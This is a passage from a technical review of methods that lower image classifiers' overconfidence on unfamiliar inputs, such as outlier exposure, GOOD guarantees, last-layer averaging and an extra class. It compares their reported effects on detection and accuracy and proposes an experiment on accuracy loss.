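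With ten classes, the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's predicted probabilities is 2.30 if the prediction is an even split, and 6.12 if one class has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, after the researchers removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets.

Outlier exposure greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar images. Averaged over several kinds of unfamiliar image, the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 classifier had to flag 34.9% of the familiar ones before outlier exposure and 9.5% afterwards. The method also worked on text, where exposure to Wikipedia sentences raised the AUROC of a film-review classifier's confidence from 0.616 to 0.893.

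Some of the improvement carried over to inputs unlike the outliers used in training. A classifier of house numbers trained with only natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters. Images distorted with noise worked poorly as outliers because the classifier memorised the noise pattern and did not detect new kinds of outliers.

The choice of outliers matters more than the exact form of the penalty. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained with CEDA's penalty but used Tiny Images as outliers instead of noise. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 rose from 0.843 to 0.918. With noise, it had fallen from 0.856 to 0.850.

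That comparison favors natural outliers, however. Both CIFAR collections were selected from Tiny Images. Removing the exact test pictures still leaves other pictures of the same things, so the classifier had probably seen many of CIFAR-100's classes as outliers. Outliers can help less when they have less in common with the test images. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images were not very informative for detecting defects in manufactured products, where a defective item may differ only subtly from a normal one.

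### When outlier exposure lowers accuracy

Li and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, three times each. Exposure improved detection of most unfamiliar images, though not of handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the known classes. These included CIFAR-10 images corrupted by changes such as blur, snow and fog, and photographs from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly.

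Other experiments don't show this loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In a test by Rashid and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.9% with ordinary training and 95.5% with outlier exposure. The corresponding figures from Bitterwolf and colleagues were 90.1% and 90.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the penalty so that it would hardly affect accuracy. These results don't show what happens on shifted images, but they suggest that the damage depends on how the training is done.

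The outlier set is a plausible cause. Li and colleagues used TIN-597, a set of photographs from ImageNet, which is also the source of STL-10 and much of CINIC-10. Their network could therefore reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on anything that looked like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, even one of a dog. That overlap wouldn't explain errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which come from the same source as the training data. The number of outliers may also matter, since each training step used 256 of them and only 128 familiar images.

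In principle, the penalty needn't cause errors, because its ideal result, Meinke and Hein's weighted average, keeps the classes in the same order. In practice, that order can become very hard to learn. Suppose a ten-class classifier would give a dog sketch a probability of 0.99 for "dog", but assigns only a 0.1% chance to the sketch being in-distribution. The averaged probability of "dog" is then 0.1009, and each other class gets 0.0999. Getting the order wrong would barely increase the training loss, so a real network may never learn it.

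Lower accuracy doesn't have to mean worse calibration. When Rashid and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, those trained with outlier exposure had the lowest calibration error. This may help a system that refers low-confidence cases to a person, but one that has to act alone still gives fewer correct answers.

### Outliers made from the training data

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) make their outliers from the training images, so they need no second collection of images. An autoencoder first turns each training image into a short list of numbers. The method then uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to divide the space of possible lists into regions, one for each training image.

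The method selects the 10% of boundaries between neighbouring regions where the angle between the two images' lists is largest. It mixes the two lists at each boundary and decodes the result. The decoded images tend to combine features of several classes. They make up half of each training batch, and the classifier is trained to split its confidence evenly across the classes when it sees them.

Tang and colleagues' method lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence from 84.2% to 13.2% on images of house numbers and from 86.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100. The drop on CIFAR-100, whose classes are close to CIFAR-10's, is much larger than the one noise produced in Hein and colleagues' experiment. Test error rose from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10, from 23.03% to 27.73% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.87% to 26.43% on ImageNet, although Tang and colleagues describe the method as not sacrificing accuracy.

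Lower confidence also didn't always make unfamiliar images easier to detect. For the ImageNet classifier, average confidence on textures fell from 46.5% to 38.8%, but FPR@95 rose slightly, from 66.1% to 66.5%. On nature photographs, FPR@95 fell from 52.8% to 49.2%.

Tang and colleagues' calibration results need checking, because the expected calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On familiar images, the ImageNet classifier's average confidence was 88.9% and its accuracy was 73.6%, a difference of 15.3 percentage points, but the reported error is 2.7. On CIFAR-100, the difference is 11.6 points and the reported error is 6.9.

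### Limits on confidence near an unfamiliar image

A tiny change to a photograph can raise the confidence of a classifier trained with outlier exposure from low to very high. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, such a classifier had 15% confidence on an image of a chimpanzee. After a change of at most 0.01 to each pixel value, it labelled the image "dog" with 100% confidence. When an attacker could alter every CIFAR-100 image in this way, the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.110.

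Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), computes an upper limit on the confidence that any such change can produce by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose that, for all permitted changes, one feature stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, and that the "dog" logit exceeds the "cat" logit by 3 times the first feature minus 2 times the second. The gap can then be at most 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6, so the probability of "dog" can't exceed 0.83. This limit always holds, but it can be too high because the two features may never reach these extremes together. Training lowers the limit on the outliers.

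GOOD guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% for the chimpanzee, but it could not do as well on every image. Tiny Images contains pictures of CIFAR-10's classes, and training for guaranteed low confidence on those pictures also lowers confidence on familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced the limit only on the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch. This version kept the ordinary accuracy of 90.1%, but its AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 0.856, compared with 0.924 for outlier exposure.

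The guaranteed AUROC under attack was 0.423, which is better than no guarantee but below chance, so it doesn't ensure that altered CIFAR-100 images usually score lower than CIFAR-10 images. ACET, trained with the same outliers, kept an AUROC of 0.745 against the attacks the researchers tried, though a better attack might lower it. Guarantees were much stronger for a classifier of house numbers. Even with changes of up to 0.03, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was at least 0.981, and its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training.

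### Limits that come from density models

The weighted average in Meinke and Hein's classifier limits confidence regardless of the network's output. Suppose there are ten classes, the in-distribution and out-distribution have equal priors, and an input's density under the in-distribution is a twentieth of its density under the out-distribution. Confidence then can't exceed about 0.14, even if the network assigns probability 1 to one class. An attacker who controls the network's output can exceed this limit only by also changing the image so that the density ratio is higher.

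The guarantee is therefore useful very far from the training data and around uniform noise, where the density models clearly favour the out-distribution. It is of little use for the chimpanzee, which resembles the training images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it guaranteed an AUROC of only 0 for small changes to natural images. Without an attacker, the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.930 on CIFAR-100 and an accuracy of 91.6%.

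### Averaging over the last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that averaging over plausible weights in just the last layer is enough to keep a network from being certain far from the data. Because the rest of the network stays fixed, this can take much less computation than a full Bayesian treatment, which averages over all the weights.

With two classes, let m be the average gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits across the plausible weights, and s the standard deviation of that gap. If the weights follow a bell curve, the average probability of "dog" is approximately

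1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = m / √(1 + πs²/8)

Suppose the features, and therefore m and s, grow in proportion to a number t as the input moves away from the training data. If m = 0.5t and s = 0.25t, z approaches 0.5 / (0.25 × √(π/8)) = 3.19 instead of growing without limit, and confidence approaches 0.96. If m = 0.5t and s = t, confidence approaches 0.69.

In general, z can't exceed ‖w‖ / √(πv/8), where ‖w‖ is the length of the average weight vector and v is the variance of the weights in the direction where they vary least. This keeps confidence below 1 at any distance, but not necessarily near 0.5. With more training data, the plausible weights usually vary less, so the limit rises. If s = 0.05t in the example, confidence approaches a value above 0.999999.

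Averaging lowers confidence without changing the predicted label, because z always has the same sign as m. With two classes, the method is therefore as accurate as using the average weights, both on familiar images and on sketches.

### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues add an extra class whose logit grows with the square of the features, which gives a stronger guarantee for distant inputs. Suppose a feature of size g gives "dog" a logit of 5g and the extra class a logit of 0.1g². At g = 10 the logits are 50 and 10, so the classifier assigns almost all the probability to "dog". At g = 100 they are 500 and 1,000, so it assigns almost all the probability to the extra class.

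For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class eventually gets the highest score in almost every direction, under conditions similar to those of the high-confidence theorem. The proof doesn't establish how far away this happens. In the example it happens beyond g = 50, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs with smaller features.

They tested it on noise multiplied by 10,000. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a network trained with outlier exposure accepted all of this noise, while their network accepted none. A network with an ordinary extra class, whose logit grows no faster than the others, accepted 20% on average over five runs. The reported margin of error implies that it accepted all of the noise in one run and none in the other four.

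Rashid and colleagues also trained the extra class on real outliers, which the guarantee doesn't require, to improve detection closer to the data. FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 58.8% to 27.3%, compared with 33.4% for outlier exposure. Accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 93.5% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 77.3% to 71.9% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Adding the extra class to an already trained network preserved more accuracy (94.5% and 76.8%), but FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 was higher, at 35.9%.

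### Low confidence on adversarial examples

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the altered dog photograph its correct label. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead teach it to become less confident as the change grows, so that a system can reject the image. If the largest value in the change is δ and the training limit is ε, the target gives the correct label a share

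(1 − δ/ε)¹⁰

and divides the rest evenly among all the classes. With ten classes, a change of a tenth of the limit has a target confidence of 0.41. At half the limit, the target is 0.101, almost an even split. During training, the attack looks for the changes that give a wrong label the highest confidence.

Researchers hope the classifier will also stay unsure about larger changes, which it never saw in training. Stutz and colleagues report that the protection carried over to larger changes and to other types of attack, and that accuracy on unaltered images was higher than with ordinary adversarial training. But the system rejects many altered photographs that still show a dog, instead of labelling them correctly. Tramèr's theorem also applies, so rejecting such images reliably should be nearly as hard as labelling them.

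Ordinary adversarial training also lowers confidence, without a penalty designed to do so. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski et al., 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained counterparts and found that the adversarially trained ones were less overconfident, even on unaltered images.

Suppose a two-class network can label only 70% of attacked training images correctly. Its average loss on them is 1.39 if it is always 99% confident, but 0.61 if it is always 70% confident. Training on attacked images therefore favours lower confidence on them, which may carry over to unaltered images because they lie close by. Lower confidence is an improvement only as long as it brings confidence closer to accuracy, and it doesn't show that these networks can recognise an aeroplane as unfamiliar.

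### Comparing the methods

The table compares each method with ordinary training in the same test. The networks differ between tests, so the change within a row is more informative than the difference between rows. The AUROC measures how well each network tells CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD task.

| Method | Test by | What it guarantees | AUROC, ordinary to new | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ordinary to new |
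|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA with noise | Hein and colleagues | Nothing | 0.856 to 0.850 | 91.1% to 91.1% |
| ACET with noise | Hein and colleagues | Nothing | 0.856 to 0.852 | 91.1% to 91.6% |
| ACET with real images | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Nothing | 0.843 to 0.907 | 90.1% to 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Nothing | 0.843 to 0.924 | 90.1% to 90.7% |
| Density models | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Near-even split far away, low confidence around noise | 0.843 to 0.930 | 90.1% to 91.6% |
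| GOOD, 80% of outliers | Bitterwolf and colleagues | A computed limit on confidence under small changes | 0.843 to 0.856 | 90.1% to 90.1% |
| Extra class | Rashid and colleagues | Extra class wins far enough away | 0.900 to 0.943 | 94.9% to 93.5% |
| Optimal-transport outliers | Tang and colleagues | Nothing | Not reported | 94.2% to 92.5% |
| Last-layer averaging | Kristiadi and colleagues | Confidence stays below 1 far away | Not in these tests | Label unchanged with two classes |

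The methods with the best results on CIFAR-100 all used real outliers in training. No guarantee in the table covers unaltered photographs of unfamiliar objects. GOOD comes closest, because one can compute its limit for any given photograph, but that limit may be high. The accuracy figures are also incomplete, because they cover only ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the loss that Li and colleagues consider most harmful was on shifted images.

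### An experiment on the cost

A system can avoid labelling errors caused by outlier exposure by using two networks. An ordinary network supplies the label, and the system accepts it only if a second network, trained with outliers, has high enough confidence. Accuracy before rejection is exactly that of the ordinary network. However, the system may still reject a dog sketch that the ordinary network labelled correctly, so an experiment should measure both accuracy on shifted images and the share of correctly labelled shifted images that the system rejects.

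Researchers could train the same network with several outlier sets of equal size. One set would contain only sketches and paintings of unknown objects, so that an unusual style always went with a low-confidence target. Another version would add correctly labelled sketches and paintings of the known classes, so that style alone no longer indicated whether confidence should be low. A control network would be trained on the same labelled pictures without any outliers, to separate the benefit of extra data from the effect of the penalty.

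The test would show each network known and unknown objects in styles absent from all the training, such as embroidery. The researchers would set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown objects, then count the known objects that the network labelled correctly but rejected. They would repeat this with different penalty weights, amounts of exposure and network sizes.

If the labelled sketches and paintings brought accuracy back to the control's level while the network still detected unknown objects in new styles, badly chosen outliers would explain the loss that Li and colleagues measured. If accuracy stayed lower under every outlier set but not in the two-network system, the loss would come from using one network both to classify objects and to detect unknown ones. If even the two-network system kept rejecting embroidered dogs along with embroidered aeroplanes, that would be the best evidence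 that this kind of training can't separate an unfamiliar style from an unfamiliar object.
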